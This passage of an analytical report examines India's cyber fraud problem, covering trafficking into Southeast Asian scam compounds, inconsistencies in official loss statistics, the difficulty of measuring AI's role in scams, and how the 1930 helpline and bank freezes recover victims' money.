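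Two NIA cases had gone further. In February 2026 the agency charged three people over the trafficking of young Indians to Myawaddy in Myanmar. One of them, a suspected Chinese national, was still at large, according to News On AIR's *NIA Charges Three in Myanmar-Based Human Trafficking and Cyber Fraud Racket* (2026). In May it charged five more people before a special court in Patna, in a case involving Cambodia. Kashmir Life (2026) reports that the alleged leader, Anand Kumar Singh, had absconded. Prokerala's *NIA raids six locations in Bihar, UP and Delhi* (2026) describes searches in July of premises linked to associates and supporters of the accused.

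State police in Rajasthan, using intelligence from I4C, had arrested eight people by August 2026 over a network that promised recruits $800 to $1,000 a month, according to Prokerala's *Rajasthan Police arrest three more in cyber slavery racket* (2026). Karnataka's police cybercrime unit helped two Indians leave a scam compound in Myanmar in July, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Karnataka Cyber Command Rescues Two Indians From Myanmar Scam Compound* (2026).

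In these cases, the NIA charged eight people and the CBI or Rajasthan police arrested another twelve, for a total of 20. This is not a national total, and it doesn't show how many recruiters the courts have convicted. Telangana Today's *CBI cracks down on digital arrest scam, chargesheet filed against 13 accused* reports charges in another CBI case, but that is a fraud case over a scam that the CBI linked to compounds where trafficked Indians make the calls.

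By October 2025, the government's emigration website listed 3,505 illegal recruitment agents, though most may have no connection to scams. Arresting an agent stops that agent's recruiting and may lead police to others, but a compound can find a replacement quickly. Survivors told OHCHR that managers offered workers $300 to $500, and sometimes up to $2,000, for each new recruit.

### What AI changes for the workers

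Generative AI lets a recruiter write a fluent job advertisement in almost any language. OHCHR also cites evidence that criminals use AI to search social media for people who seem short of money or unhappy at work. But most survivors in both samples were recruited through someone they trusted, as were 79% of the 62 people in another study that OHCHR cites. A charity told a 2025 workshop that compounds were relying more on human recruiters in workers' home countries. People may still trust an AI-written advertisement if a friend passes it on. One Thai woman's partner sent her a Facebook post about a restaurant job, and a friend who worked in Cambodia said the hiring process looked normal.

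Some evidence supports Di Girolamo's argument that translation software lets compounds recruit people regardless of the languages they know. An expert told OHCHR about survivors who did not know how to use a phone, although 11 of OHCHR's own 19 interviewees had a graduate degree. However, Andriyanto and colleagues found that compounds still preferred multilingual workers who were comfortable with computers, and UNODC reported in July 2026 that operators wanted more recruits from outside Asia as they entered new markets.

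Inside scam compounds, AI mostly helps managers, because monitoring software makes it easier for them to enforce quotas and harder for workers to use a work computer to call for help.

Automation could reduce trafficking because scam companies hold most trafficked workers to write messages. If a model writes them more cheaply, a compound needs fewer recruits and pays fewer commissions to agents in India. This reasoning depends on captives being valuable mainly for their work.

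Andriyanto and colleagues list payments linked to trafficking, including ransoms and the sale of workers between compounds, among the industry's main sources of revenue. If a company pays $2,000 for a recruit, the top of the range survivors mentioned, and later collects a $3,000 ransom, it has $1,000 to cover food and guards even if the person never sends a scam message. Compounds also need things that a chatbot cannot provide, such as a bank account in a real person's name. OHCHR spoke to survivors whom managers had forced to open accounts. It also reports that sexual violence and forced prostitution have increased sharply since 2024.

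Ransom alone is a less reliable business, because many families are poor and can pay only once. Automation would therefore probably reduce the number of people compounds want, but those already inside could be worse off. A manager who no longer needs a worker's typing may demand a higher ransom or sell the worker to another compound. Recruitment continues in the meantime. *I4C Warns of Social Media Job Scams Luring Indians* (The Asian Age, 26 November 2026) reported a new official warning about job offers that lead to compounds in Myanmar.

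## What the fraud statistics count

India's most quoted fraud figures come from the National Cyber Crime Reporting Portal (NCRP), which I4C runs. Victims file complaints there, online or with help from the 1930 telephone helpline, and state how much they lost. The government adds up these amounts, so the totals leave out losses that victims never report and include money that banks later put on hold.

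Officials usually give the sums in crore and the number of complaints in lakh. One lakh is 100,000 and one crore is 10 million, so Rs 1,000 crore is 10 billion rupees, or a little over $100 million.

### Complaints and losses since 2021

| Period | Complaints | Reported losses (Rs crore) | Mean per complaint (Rs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 262,000 | 551 | 21,000 |
| 2022 | 694,000 | 2,290 | 33,000 |
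| 2023 | 1,310,000 | 7,465 | 57,000 |
| 2024 | 1,918,000 | 22,848 | 119,000 |
| 2025 | 2,402,000 | 22,495 | 94,000 |
| January–June 2026 | 1,270,000 | 10,178 | 80,000 |

The figures for complaints and losses from 2021 to 2025 come from a government reply to parliament, reported in Millennium Post's *MHA*. The 2026 figures come from a Home Ministry meeting, according to Outlook Money's *Cyber Fraud Complaints Continue To Rise; Maharashtra Records Highest Losses*.

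Between 2021 and 2024, fraud complaints in India rose about sevenfold and reported losses about 41-fold. *The Data Behind India's Digital Fraud Surge* (Vissamsetti, 2026) attributes part of the rise in complaints to better reporting. The government launched its system for passing fraud reports to banks, the Citizen Financial Cyber Fraud Reporting and Management System (CFCFRMS), only in 2021, and few people can have known about it that year. Better reporting doesn't easily explain why the mean loss also rose nearly sixfold, unless people with large losses were slower to start reporting them.

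In 2025 complaints rose by a quarter but losses fell by 1.5%, so the average loss per complaint fell. It fell again in the first half of 2026. A source told The New Indian Express for *Over 80 per cent of India's cyber fraud losses since 2020* (2026) that the average had increased significantly over time, but that was true only until 2024.

The 2026 figures may still rise. Doubling the first-half total gives about Rs 20,400 crore for the year, 10% less than in 2025. But the total first published for 2025 later grew by 14%, and a similar revision would put 2026 slightly above 2025.

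### Two totals for 2025

On 3 January 2026, the Indian news agency IANS reported 2,177,524 complaints and losses of Rs 19,813 crore for 2025. On 18 February, *Over 24 Lakh Cyber Complaints, ₹22,495 Crore Fraud Reported In 2025* (Sharma, 2026) gave the higher loss total shown in the table, roughly $2.5 billion.

The higher total for 2025 is the current one. In July 2026 The New Indian Express put combined losses for 2024 and 2025 at Rs 45,344 crore, which fits only the higher figure. The lower figure is part of the six-year total of Rs 52,976 crore in Sharma's *Citizens Lost Over ₹52,976 Crore To Cyber Frauds In 6 Years*, which came from a discussion at India's National Human Rights Commission. With the current figure for 2025, the six-year total is about Rs 55,660 crore.

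The most likely reason for the difference is that the first count ended early. The later count has 224,000 more complaints, about 34 days' worth at the average rate for 2025, so I4C may have taken the first count in late November. The additional losses are about 44 days' worth, so either losses were unusually high in the last weeks of the year or I4C also raised some of the earlier amounts.

Both totals cover only financial fraud. The portal also takes complaints about crimes against women and children and about other cybercrime. ThePrint's *Cybercrime saw 24% spike in 2025* gives 2.815 million reports of all kinds for that year. About 85% of them concerned financial fraud.

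The number of complaints for 2024 is also easy to get wrong. The Week's *Citizens lost over Rs 22 845 crore to cyber criminals in 2024* (2025) quotes a minister who told parliament there were 3,637,288 incidents of financial fraud. That number appears to be the sum of two counts in Inc42's *Indians Lost INR 22,845 Cr To Cyber Fraud In 2024*, 1.918 million complaints on the NCRP and 1.718 million through CFCFRMS. Victims can reach CFCFRMS through the NCRP, so many complaints are probably in both counts. Dividing the losses by the combined number gives an average of about Rs 63,000, roughly half the figure in the table.

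Some published figures are plainly misprints. Press Information Bureau's *Curbing Cyber Frauds in Digital India* (2025) gives the frauds reported on the portal as "₹36.45 lakh", or about $40,000, but the number must refer to complaints. IANS printed 21 crore (210 million) complaints for 2025 instead of 21 lakh (2.1 million). *Cyber fraud reporting system helped save Rs 11K crore since 2021* (Ranjan, 2026) reports losses exceeding Rs 55,050 crore for 2021 to 2025, but the yearly figures add up to Rs 55,649 crore.

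### What the average hides

The mean loss per complaint was about Rs 1.19 lakh in 2024. For 2025 it was about Rs 91,000 on the early count and Rs 94,000 on the current one. Possibly few victims lost close to the mean. If 99 people lose Rs 10,000 each and one person loses Rs 84 lakh, the mean is also about Rs 94,000, but the median, or middle, loss is Rs 10,000. Published totals are not enough to calculate the median for actual complaints.

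People the government classes as senior citizens filed 103,488 complaints in 2025 and lost Rs 4,005 crore, according to ANI's *Cyber Fraud* (2026). That is 4% of the complaints but 18% of the money lost, or about Rs 387,000 per complaint. Women filed 463,114 complaints and lost Rs 3,765 crore, or about Rs 81,000 per complaint. The ministry's combined figure of Rs 7,770 crore for the two groups may count older women twice.

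The type of fraud matters even more. ThePrint reports that investment fraud made up 35% of cases in 2025 and 76% of losses. Sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish sexual images, made up 19% of cases and 4% of losses. The average investment case therefore cost about ten times as much as the average sextortion case. Digital arrest accounted for 6% of cases and 9% of losses.

In the first half of 2026, Uttar Pradesh had the most complaints of any Indian state, but Maharashtra had the highest total losses. The average loss per complaint was about Rs 40,000 in Uttar Pradesh and Rs 104,000 in Maharashtra.

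The lower mean in 2025 doesn't necessarily show that scammers took less from each victim. The portal received 484,000 more complaints than in 2024. Adding that many complaints about trivial sums to the 2024 complaints would have lowered the mean to about Rs 95,000.

### Tracing losses to Southeast Asia

Officials often attribute about half of India's losses to Southeast Asia, but the figures behind this claim measure different things. The Tatva, an Indian news site, reported that I4C traced more than half of the roughly Rs 7,000 crore lost in the first five months of 2025 to Cambodia, Myanmar, Vietnam, Laos and Thailand. It also quoted an official's monthly figures for losses to the region: Rs 1,192 crore in January, 951 in February, 1,000 in March, 731 in April and 999 in May. These add up to Rs 4,873 crore, about 70% of the total.

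IANS gave a figure of 45% for the whole of 2025, but this was a share of complaints rather than money, and it covered only Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos. It could be consistent with the higher share of money if gangs in Southeast Asia specialise in investment fraud, because each complaint against them would then involve more money than average. In that case, 45% of Rs 22,495 crore would understate what they took from Indians.

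The officials did not explain how they traced the losses. A typical complaint contains a phone number, a bank account and perhaps a social media profile. None of these necessarily shows where the scammer was, because a gang in Cambodia can use an Indian SIM card and an Indian mule account. Login records from a messaging company could help, unless the scammer used a VPN. Returned workers can identify the scripts and personas they used. Investigators can also group complaints that involve the same device or digital wallet, so that solid evidence of the scammer's location in one complaint applies to the whole group.

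The share of complaints attributed to Southeast Asia also depends on how officials treat the ones they can't trace. Suppose they locate the scammers in 20,000 out of 100,000 complaints, and 9,000 of those lead to Southeast Asia. That is 45% of the traced complaints but 9% of the total. The true share could be between 9% and 89%, and the complaints that are easiest to trace may not be typical.

The Tatva's official said that intelligence agencies had helped identify at least 45 compounds in Cambodia, five in Laos and one in Myanmar. The Myanmar figure is clearly too low, since KK Park and Tai Chang are both there. A list of compounds also doesn't show which one took a particular victim's money. The attribution is good evidence that Southeast Asia is a major source of fraud against Indians, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

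### The forecast for 2025

The Tatva also reported that I4C had warned losses could exceed Rs 1.2 lakh crore, about $13 billion, by the end of 2025 if current trends continued. Reported losses came to less than a fifth of that.

The figures available at the time did not support the forecast. Losses of Rs 7,000 crore in five months average Rs 1,400 crore a month, or Rs 16,800 crore a year. To reach Rs 1.2 lakh crore, losses in the remaining seven months would have had to average more than Rs 16,000 crore a month, over eleven times the earlier rate. If I4C meant to include unreported losses, the forecast could have been right only if victims reported less than a fifth of the money they lost, which cannot be checked using NCRP totals.

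### Police and bank figures

The National Crime Records Bureau (NCRB), the government office that compiles police statistics, counts crimes at a later stage. Vissamsetti explains that a case enters its figures only when police register a first information report (FIR), the document that opens a criminal investigation. Ranjan reports that the NCRB recorded 101,928 cybercrime cases of all kinds in 2024, 18% more than in 2023. The Pioneer's *Telangana ranked first in cyber fraud* (2026) gives 29,758 cases for cyber fraud alone, up from 10,395 in 2020.

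The Reserve Bank of India collects reports from banks. The latest figure in IndiaSpend's *#DataViz* is for the financial year 2023–24 and covers online payment frauds of Rs 1 lakh or more.

| Source | Period | Cases | Money involved | How a case enters the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCRP | 2024 | 1,918,000 | Rs 22,848 crore | A victim complains |
| NCRB | 2024 | 29,758 | No data kept | Police register an FIR |
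| Reserve Bank | 2023–24 | 29,082 | Rs 1,457 crore | A bank reports it |

The police and bank counts are close only by coincidence. Banks can report frauds that police never register, and the Reserve Bank's figure leaves out small frauds that police can register. Banks may also leave out some scams because the customer authorised the payment.

The NCRP received about 64 fraud complaints for every fraud case in the NCRB's figures. The NCRB total therefore depends heavily on how readily police register cases, which varies widely between states, so it is a poor guide to where victims live. Telangana had 18,922 of the 29,758 cases in 2024 (64%), but only about 95,000 of the portal's 2.18 million complaints in 2025 (4%), according to early figures from IANS. Uttar Pradesh had 275,264 complaints in 2025 but wasn't among the four states with the most registered cases in 2024.

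The statistics are not much better for tracking particular scams. The NCRB has kept separate figures for investment fraud, fraudulent calls and mobile payment fraud only since 2024. Its named categories for that year add up to 17,162 cases, which leaves about 42% of the total uncategorised.

The NCRP is the most useful of the three for measuring the scale of fraud against the public, because it covers far more cases and records the money involved. The NCRB's figures are better for finding out how many complaints become criminal cases.

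### The UN's regional estimate

UNODC's July 2026 threat assessment put scam losses for 2025 at $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion, counting only victims in East Asia, Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand. China, South Korea and Taiwan reported the largest losses over the previous two years, according to The Straits Times' *Scam losses soar in Asia* (2026).

The total excludes losses by Indian, American and European victims, who are outside that region, even when the scammers were in Cambodia or Myanmar. The estimate therefore measures what people in the region lost, and the income of Southeast Asia's scam companies could be higher or lower.

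UNODC had estimated 2023 losses at $18 billion to $37 billion. The Straits Times gives the upper figure as $38 billion, but UNODC's 2024 publication gives $37 billion, as does The Standard's *Scam losses in Asian regions up to 114 bn in 2025*.

The Straits Times describes losses as "at least tripling". The upper figure rose 3.1-fold and the lower one 4.9-fold. But if the true loss was near the top of the range in 2023 and near the bottom in 2025, it rose only 2.4-fold.

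The two estimates also cover different areas, because the one for 2023 left out Australia and New Zealand, but this probably makes little difference. The smallest possible increase between the two ranges is about $51 billion. For the two countries to account for that, their roughly 33 million people would have had to lose over $1,500 each in a year.

A change of method could matter much more. News reports on the assessment, including Koroleva's, give the new range without the calculation behind it. One common approach is to multiply reported losses to allow for those that victims don't report. For example, reported losses of $30 billion would imply a total of $90 billion if victims report a third of what they lose, but $60 billion if they report half. Another approach is to multiply the estimated number of scam workers by what each brings in, which would carry over all the uncertainty about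 the workforce. Unless UNODC used the same method and assumptions for both years, part of the increase could come from the calculation. A large rise is likely, but the exact multiple is not reliable.

Estimates also depend heavily on definitions. The Asia Business Daily's *'The Whole World Was Scammed'* cites an estimate that scam groups in Southeast Asia take in $64 billion a year worldwide. That is less than UNODC's figure for losses in one region, although a worldwide total should be at least as large. The two figures may refer to different years, and UNODC's may include scams run from outside Southeast Asia.

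### Why rising losses don't measure AI's share

None of the Indian figures show whether a scammer used AI. The Home Ministry's categories include investment fraud, digital arrest and sextortion, and scammers could use a cloned voice or a translated message in any of them. According to Outlook Money, a minister told parliament in August 2026 that the NCRB does not even keep separate figures on losses from fake traffic fines. The Press Information Bureau reported in 2025 that deepfake cases were rising but gave no number.

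UNODC's assessment describes criminals using AI for phishing messages, live deepfake calls and translation, according to Fortune's *U.N. reports Southeast Asia’s criminal networks are using tech* (2026). Neither Fortune's article nor Koroleva's gives an estimate of how much of the loss involved AI.

Growth in losses doesn't show how much AI has helped scammers. India's reported losses tripled in 2024 and fell slightly in 2025, while language models became better and cheaper in both years. The fall doesn't show that AI was useless to scammers. If AI had raised losses by 30%, and bank checks, public warnings and the blocking of SIM cards had then cut them by 25%, the total would have fallen by 2.5%.

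Reported losses can also grow without any increase in fraud. If the share of victims who complain rises from 20% to 30%, and the new complainants lost as much on average as the others, reported losses rise by half. More Indians started using digital payments in these years, and scam companies turned to foreign victims. These changes would have raised reported losses even without generative AI.

Even a perfect record of which scams used AI would not be enough, because many of them would have worked without it. Two quantities matter: the share of losses that comes from AI-assisted scams (p), and how many times as much money those scams brought in as the same gangs would have taken without AI (r). The share of all losses that AI added is then

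p × (1 − 1/r)

Suppose 60% of losses come from AI-assisted scams (p = 0.6) and AI raises the takings of those scams by a quarter (r = 1.25). AI then added 12% of total losses. If it doubled their takings, it added 30%. If the gangs would have made just as much without AI, it added nothing, although 60% of losses would still be counted as "AI-enabled". Headlines about AI fraud usually concern the share of losses, p, but the increase in takings, r, matters just as much and is harder to measure.

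### Data that could answer the question

A random sample of complaints could help to estimate p. Investigators would have to examine the messages, recordings and files themselves, because victims often can't tell whether a voice or face was real. With 1,000 complaints, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. But a few large cases account for most of the money, so the sample should include extra large cases, and the calculation should adjust for them. Investigators would still miss many translated messages, which may look like any other text, unless they had the scammers' computers.

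Seized computers could also help estimate r. If police recovered a team's SCRM Champion records, they could check how its reply rates and takings changed after it started using AI, and compare those changes with those of a similar team that didn't use AI.

Researchers could also check whether the cryptocurrency income of scam networks that TRM Labs had linked to 007TG fell in the weeks after it closed in December 2025, compared with that of networks that had never bought its software. A fall would suggest that the software had helped the networks make money, although part of its value came from managing accounts rather than from AI. The effect might be small if customers quickly found a replacement, and the destruction of KK Park around the same time could distort the result.

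AI companies can see scammers' requests but not how much victims reported losing. NCRP complaints record those losses, often with the phone numbers and bank accounts the scammers used. If OpenAI gave I4C the phone numbers and bank accounts that appear in banned scammers' chats, I4C could search for them in the complaints and link a known use of AI to a reported loss.

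## Reporting a fraud and freezing the money

Banks can use the account numbers in a victim's complaint to look for the money before launderers move it out of reach, which is more urgent than compiling statistics.

### From the 1930 call to the refund

An Indian victim can call the 1930 helpline or file a complaint on the National Cyber Crime Reporting Portal (NCRP), which the Ministry of Home Affairs launched in August 2019. The operator asks for the amount, time and transaction number of the payment, and the account it came from. The transaction number is the most useful detail because a bank can use it to find the payment even if nobody knows who the scammer is. A victim who reports by phone still has to complete the complaint on the portal.

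The operator enters the details in CFCFRMS, the system that connects police with banks and payment companies. CFCFRMS creates a ticket, gives the victim an acknowledgement number and alerts the victim's bank, which looks up the account that received the payment. If the money is still there, the receiving bank puts a lien on it, which stops the account holder from moving that amount. If the money has been moved to another account, the bank records that account and the ticket passes to the bank that holds it. This continues until a bank finds some of the money or the rest has been withdrawn as cash or converted to cryptocurrency.

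A lien keeps the money where it is, and the victim then needs an order to get it back. In May 2026 the ministry opened the Money Restoration Module, an online route for sums up to Rs 50,000 (about $550). Applicants need the 14-digit acknowledgement number but no FIR or court order, according to Free Press Journal's *relief for cyber scam victims*. The module can refund only money that a bank has managed to hold. Victims with larger sums on hold usually have to go to court, or to a Lok Adalat, a sitting where many cases are settled by agreement in a day.

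The online route still involves paperwork. In Delhi, victims must visit a police station with an indemnity bond on stamp paper, according to Newswav's *Delhi*. Police there had received 70 requests and paid 34. Another 22 stalled because the complainants did not respond to repeated messages. Some may have thought an unexpected call about a refund was another scam.

On 30 November 2026 the Supreme Court gave banks 48 hours to release frozen money after a refund order (Hindustan Times, *Digital fraud*, 2026). *Digital arrest scams* (Mohanty, 2026) describes the direction as an interim order in a case the court had opened on its own initiative in 2025. The deadline should help victims who already have a refund order, but it does not shorten the months that some may spend getting one.

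### Twenty minutes or a day

Suppose a victim sends Rs 9 lakh, about $10,000, to mule account A at 10:00. The launderers split most of it between accounts B and C, then pass it to D and E, and move almost all of it out of the banks by 11:00. The victim calls the 1930 helpline at 10:20 in one version and a day later in the other. The times are invented, but the order of events follows the procedure.

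| Account | What the launderers do | Held after a call at 10:20 | Held after a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (first layer) | Send Rs 4 lakh each to B and C at 10:10; withdraw Rs 90,000 at 10:50 | Rs 1 lakh, at 10:30 | Rs 10,000 |
| B (second layer) | Send Rs 4 lakh to D at 10:40 | Rs 4 lakh, at 10:35 | Nothing |
| C (second layer) | Send Rs 4 lakh to E at 10:40 | Nothing; its bank looks at 10:45 | Nothing |
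| D (third layer) | Empty it by 11:00 | Nothing; the money never arrives | Nothing |
| E (third layer) | Turn half into cryptocurrency at 10:50, the rest at 11:00 | Rs 2 lakh, at 10:55 | Nothing |
| Total | | Rs 7 lakh (78%) | Rs 10,000 (1%) |

The amount saved also depends on how quickly each bank acts. B's bank acted ten minutes before C's and saved Rs 4 lakh. By the time anyone stopped the money that went through C, only Rs 2 lakh was left. Even a victim who does everything right can lose money if one bank has nobody watching its tickets at night.

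A victim who called after twenty minutes would be too late to stop some launderers. If they moved the money every five minutes, like the network in Colombian prisons, it would pass through all three layers before the call. After a day, police can still trace the money through bank records, but little is left to freeze.

### Why the hold comes before the proof

When a ticket arrives, the bank has one person's word that a payment was fraudulent. It holds the money anyway because it can lift a mistaken hold but can rarely recover money that has reached a crypto wallet.

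Suppose nine in ten complaints are genuine, and each concerns Rs 1 lakh that will leave the account by tomorrow unless the bank holds it. If the bank spends a day checking first, victims lose an average of Rs 90,000 per complaint. Holding the money at once wrongly ties up an honest person's Rs 1 lakh in one case in ten. Even if a day's hold costs that person Rs 5,000 in missed payments, the average cost is only Rs 500 per complaint.

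Once the money is on hold, it is safe, and a delay in checking the case does not protect the victim any further. The delay does more harm to an honest account holder every day. The need for speed justifies an immediate hold followed by a quick check, but not a hold that lasts for months because nobody has looked at the case.

### How much banks hold and how much victims get back

The government often says that CFCFRMS "saved" Rs 8,189 crore (about $900 million) between its launch in 2021 and 31 December 2025. Ranjan reports that this money was under lien, so "saved" here means that a bank had stopped it from moving. The Press Information Bureau gave an earlier running total of Rs 5,489 crore in October 2025, and The Pioneer reported that the total had reached Rs 11,158 crore by 30 June 2026.

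Comparing the total saved over several years with a single year's losses makes the system look far better than it is. IANS's *Rs 8,000 crore saved from cyber criminals by govt agencies* (2026) reports that the home minister, Amit Shah, said agencies had saved or frozen over Rs 8,000 crore out of Rs 20,000 crore by the end of November 2025, which would be 40%. But the Rs 8,000 crore had built up over almost five years, and Rs 20,000 crore is close to the reported losses for 2025 alone.

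| Period | Reported losses (Rs crore) | Held (Rs crore) | Share held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2025 | 55,649 | 8,189 | 15% |
| January–June 2026 | 10,178 | 2,969 | 29% |
| 2021–June 2026 | 65,827 | 11,158 | 17% |

The amount for early 2026 is the difference between the two running totals. The higher share suggests that banks have become faster or that more victims report in time, though some of the new holds may relate to complaints from 2025. If I4C later raises its loss figure by as much as it did for 2025, the share would be about 26%, still well above the earlier average.

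By mid-2026, banks had held some money in 3.28 million complaints, roughly four in ten. The average was about Rs 34,000 per complaint.

Refunds are much smaller. The Home Ministry has given a national figure of only Rs 167 crore, which can't be complete if Telangana's figures are right. IANS's *Telangana Police facilitates refund of Rs 139 crore to cyber fraud victims* (2026) reports that the state's Cyber Security Bureau had helped return Rs 514.93 crore to 73,204 victims since it began work. Of this, Rs 139.68 crore came in 2026, so refunds in Telangana alone had reached about Rs 375 crore by the end of 2025. The ministry may have counted only one kind of refund. Even if the true national figure were several times higher, most of the held money would not have reached victims by the end of that year.

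In Telangana, one Lok Adalat in September 2026 returned Rs 42.28 crore to 3,896 people, about Rs 109,000 each. The online module, which the state had used since June, had returned Rs 27.23 crore to 9,355 people, about Rs 29,000 each. The module reaches more people, but its limit excludes most of the money.

Apraj reports in *Mumbai Police Help 6,096 Cyber Fraud Victims Recover ₹3.97 Crore* that banks blocked Rs 18.27 crore in 24,860 cases over two months. Police found Rs 16.18 crore of it eligible for refund, and victims had received Rs 3.97 crore, or 22% of the blocked amount. Police were still processing the rest, so the final share should be higher.

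### Blocking the next payment

Complaints also help the authorities stop later frauds, because gangs reuse phone numbers, handsets and accounts. By the end of 2025 the government had blocked 1.22 million SIM cards and 303,000 IMEIs, the numbers that identify individual handsets, at the request of police. Six months later the totals were 1.58 million SIM cards and 577,000 handsets (Mehta, 2026, *Centre Blocks 3,718 Fraudulent Apps, Saves ₹11,158 Crore From Cyber Fraud*). Blocking a handset costs a gang more than blocking a SIM, because a new card won't make the phone work again, but neither is expensive to replace for a gang that takes lakhs from one victim.

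In September 2024 I4C and the banks launched a suspect registry, a shared list of details linked to fraud. Sharma reports that by the end of 2025 the participants had shared details of 2.65 million first-layer mule accounts, the ones that receive money directly from victims. Banks can decline payments to listed accounts. A new mule account works until somebody complains about it or a bank notices a pattern such as large deposits from strangers that leave within minutes. The Reserve Bank's innovation hub has built a machine-learning tool, MuleHunter.AI, to look for such patterns.

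The telecom department runs a separate tool for phone numbers, the Financial Fraud Risk Indicator, which rates suspicious numbers as medium, high or very high risk. Banks and payment apps can use the rating to warn a customer or stop a payment to an account linked to the number. Governance Now's *₹5,000 crore saved from suspected financial fraud* (2026) reports that the tool prevented Rs 5,044 crore of suspected losses in its first fifteen months, including Rs 660 crore in the first six. By these figures, the monthly average rose from Rs 110 crore in the first six months to about Rs 487 crore in the next nine, a little over four times as much. The article gives the increase as nearly eight times because it compares the fifteen-month total with the six-month total.

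Participants in the suspect registry had declined transactions worth Rs 9,055 crore by the end of 2025, more than CFCFRMS had held since 2021. But declined payments are weaker evidence of money saved than money held. A victim who still believes the scammer may try again with another account, and if the bank declines that payment too, the same money is counted twice. Some of the declined payments were probably legitimate. The same blocked payment could also be counted under both the registry and the risk indicator, so their totals should not be added together. Still, stopping a payment is better for the victim than trying to recover it, because the money never leaves the account and no refund order is needed.

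In August 2026 the Supreme Court ordered the Reserve Bank to write, within four weeks, a standard procedure for handling mule accounts, according to Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court issues directions to curb digital arrest scams*.

### When the account belongs to someone innocent

Tracing stolen money can lead to the accounts of people who did nothing wrong. If a mule spends Rs 5,000 of it on a phone, the shopkeeper's account is next in the chain, and the transaction record doesn't show whether that account belongs to a shop or another mule.

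If the bank puts a lien on the disputed Rs 5,000, the shopkeeper can carry on trading. But if it freezes the whole account, the shopkeeper can't pay suppliers or rent, and the harm may be far greater than Rs 5,000. The officer who asked for the freeze may also be in another state.

LiveLaw's *Problem With CFCFRMS* claims that police freeze the accounts of thousands of unconnected people every day. It says investigators rarely answer the phone, and may tell account holders to travel to their station and then refuse to clear the account. It adds that victims often can't get the frozen money either, so that "everyone is a victim and nobody is accountable." This is a legal commentator's argument rather than a count, but it identifies a real weakness, which is that police and banks have a strong reason to freeze an account quickly and much less reason to review it.

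On 2 January 2026 the Home Ministry issued a new procedure for handling these complaints. Open's *Supreme Court Cracks Down on 'Digital Arrest' Scams* reports that the Supreme Court's August directions also asked High Courts to tell lower courts about the new grievance route for account holders. A shopkeeper who can show an invoice should not need a lawyer to regain access to an account, and the test of the route will be how quickly it handles such cases.

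Freezes can hurt fraud victims as well, because some mules are people who have already lost their savings to a romance scam.

### Why victims wait or say nothing

Many victims don't call within 20 minutes because they don't yet know anything is wrong. The businessman in Kozhikode who trusted a fake video of the finance minister made 30 payments. By the last one, it was surely too late for any bank to recover the first. Even when a victim discovers a fraud late, reporting it at once can still help, because the latest payment may still be in a mule account even if the earlier ones have gone.

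Victims of a digital arrest report the fraud late because they are isolated and believe they are already talking to the police.

Victims may still believe the scammer after a warning. In a romance scam, accepting the warning means accepting the loss of a partner as well as the money, and the supposed partner will have an explanation for every delay. A bank employee who calls to ask about a payment is a stranger contradicting someone the victim has talked to every day for months.

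Others understand what happened but stay quiet out of shame. Sextortion victims may have to describe or hand over intimate pictures. Older people may worry that their children will take control of their finances. People who borrowed money to invest may not have told the lender or their spouse.

Some victims also don't report fraud because they expect little from the police, who registered FIRs for about 3% of financial fraud complaints between 2021 and 2025. Someone who lost Rs 2,000 may reasonably decide that an afternoon of forms isn't worth it. But their complaint could put a mule account on the suspect registry before another victim pays into it, even though they would never see that benefit themselves.

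### How many victims report

Surveys can find victims who never complained, but the results depend heavily on the questions. The official Crime Survey for England and Wales covers fraud among other crimes. Interviewers ask roughly 30,000 adults a year at home whether anyone has tricked or deceived them out of money or goods, and then whether they reported it. Fewer than one in seven frauds reach the police or the national fraud reporting service. Many of the frauds counted are card frauds that the bank has already refunded, so victims of large scams probably report more often.

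In the United States, Keith Anderson's *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (2021) used three Federal Trade Commission surveys of several thousand adults each. Interviewers asked about particular experiences, such as paying for a prize that never came, so that people who didn't think of themselves as fraud victims would still be counted. Most of the losses were small, and only 4.8% of the victims had complained to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints about companies.

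India has no regular official survey of this kind. LocalCircles, an Indian polling platform, reported in 2024 that about six in ten people did not report financial fraud to regulators or the police. Its survey that year drew some 23,000 responses from about 300 districts. The respondents had signed up to the platform and chosen to answer, so they were probably more at ease online and more willing to complain than most Indians. The survey also asked about fraud against family members, so it is harder to compare with the other surveys.

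The Indian rate could therefore be well below 40%, and none of the three figures can safely be used to estimate total losses from reported losses. If people who lose Rs 10 lakh report much more often than people who lose Rs 1,000, the NCRP could miss most frauds and still record most of the money lost.

### Police and bankers in one office

Singapore's police opened their Anti-Scam Centre in 2019 and brought in staff from several large banks. An officer who receives a report can ask a banker in the same room to trace the payment and freeze the account, instead of sending a request to the bank's head office. In India, a report may have to pass between a state helpline and several banks and payment companies. I4C has its own joint office, the Cyber Fraud Mitigation Centre, but it handles reports from a population more than 200 times as large as Singapore's.

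In 2024 Singapore's police recovered more than S$182 million, around 17% of that year's reported scam losses of about S$1.1 billion. If "recovered" includes money that was still frozen, this rate should be compared with the money Indian banks hold (15% for 2021 to 2025 and perhaps 29% in early 2026) rather than with refunds. On that comparison, Singapore's closer cooperation doesn't produce a clearly better result. One reason is that about a quarter of its 2024 losses were in cryptocurrency, which a local bank can't freeze once it has left. The mix of frauds also matters, since a centre will hear about long investment scams later than about fake shopping sites.

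Singapore has gone further than India in dealing with victims who still believe the scammer. Under a law that took effect in July 2025, police who have reason to think a person is about to pay a scammer can order banks to restrict that person's account for up to 30 days, and can extend the order. The account holder can still ask for money for daily expenses. The power is a serious intrusion on someone who has committed no crime, and a mistaken order could block a genuine purchase. But it can stop the money before it leaves the account, so police do not have to trace it, and it gives relatives time to talk to the victim.

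### AI after the payment

A scam company benefits when a victim keeps hoping to get the money back, because the victim then delays reporting the fraud. Before chatbots, a worker who kept reassuring a victim with no money left had less time for new targets. A chatbot can explain a frozen withdrawal, apologise for the delay and promise an answer tomorrow, using almost none of a worker's time. If it delays the victim's call to 1930 by an hour, the launderers in the example above have time to finish moving the money.

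Nobody has shown how often this happens. I4C could check, because complaints record when the victim paid and when they reported the fraud. A gap that had grown for romance and investment scams, but not for frauds that need little conversation, would be some evidence that longer deception was delaying complaints, although better human scripts could have the same effect. AI can also shorten the gap if a chatbot's warning about a suspicious message prompts the victim to call the helpline while a bank can still act.

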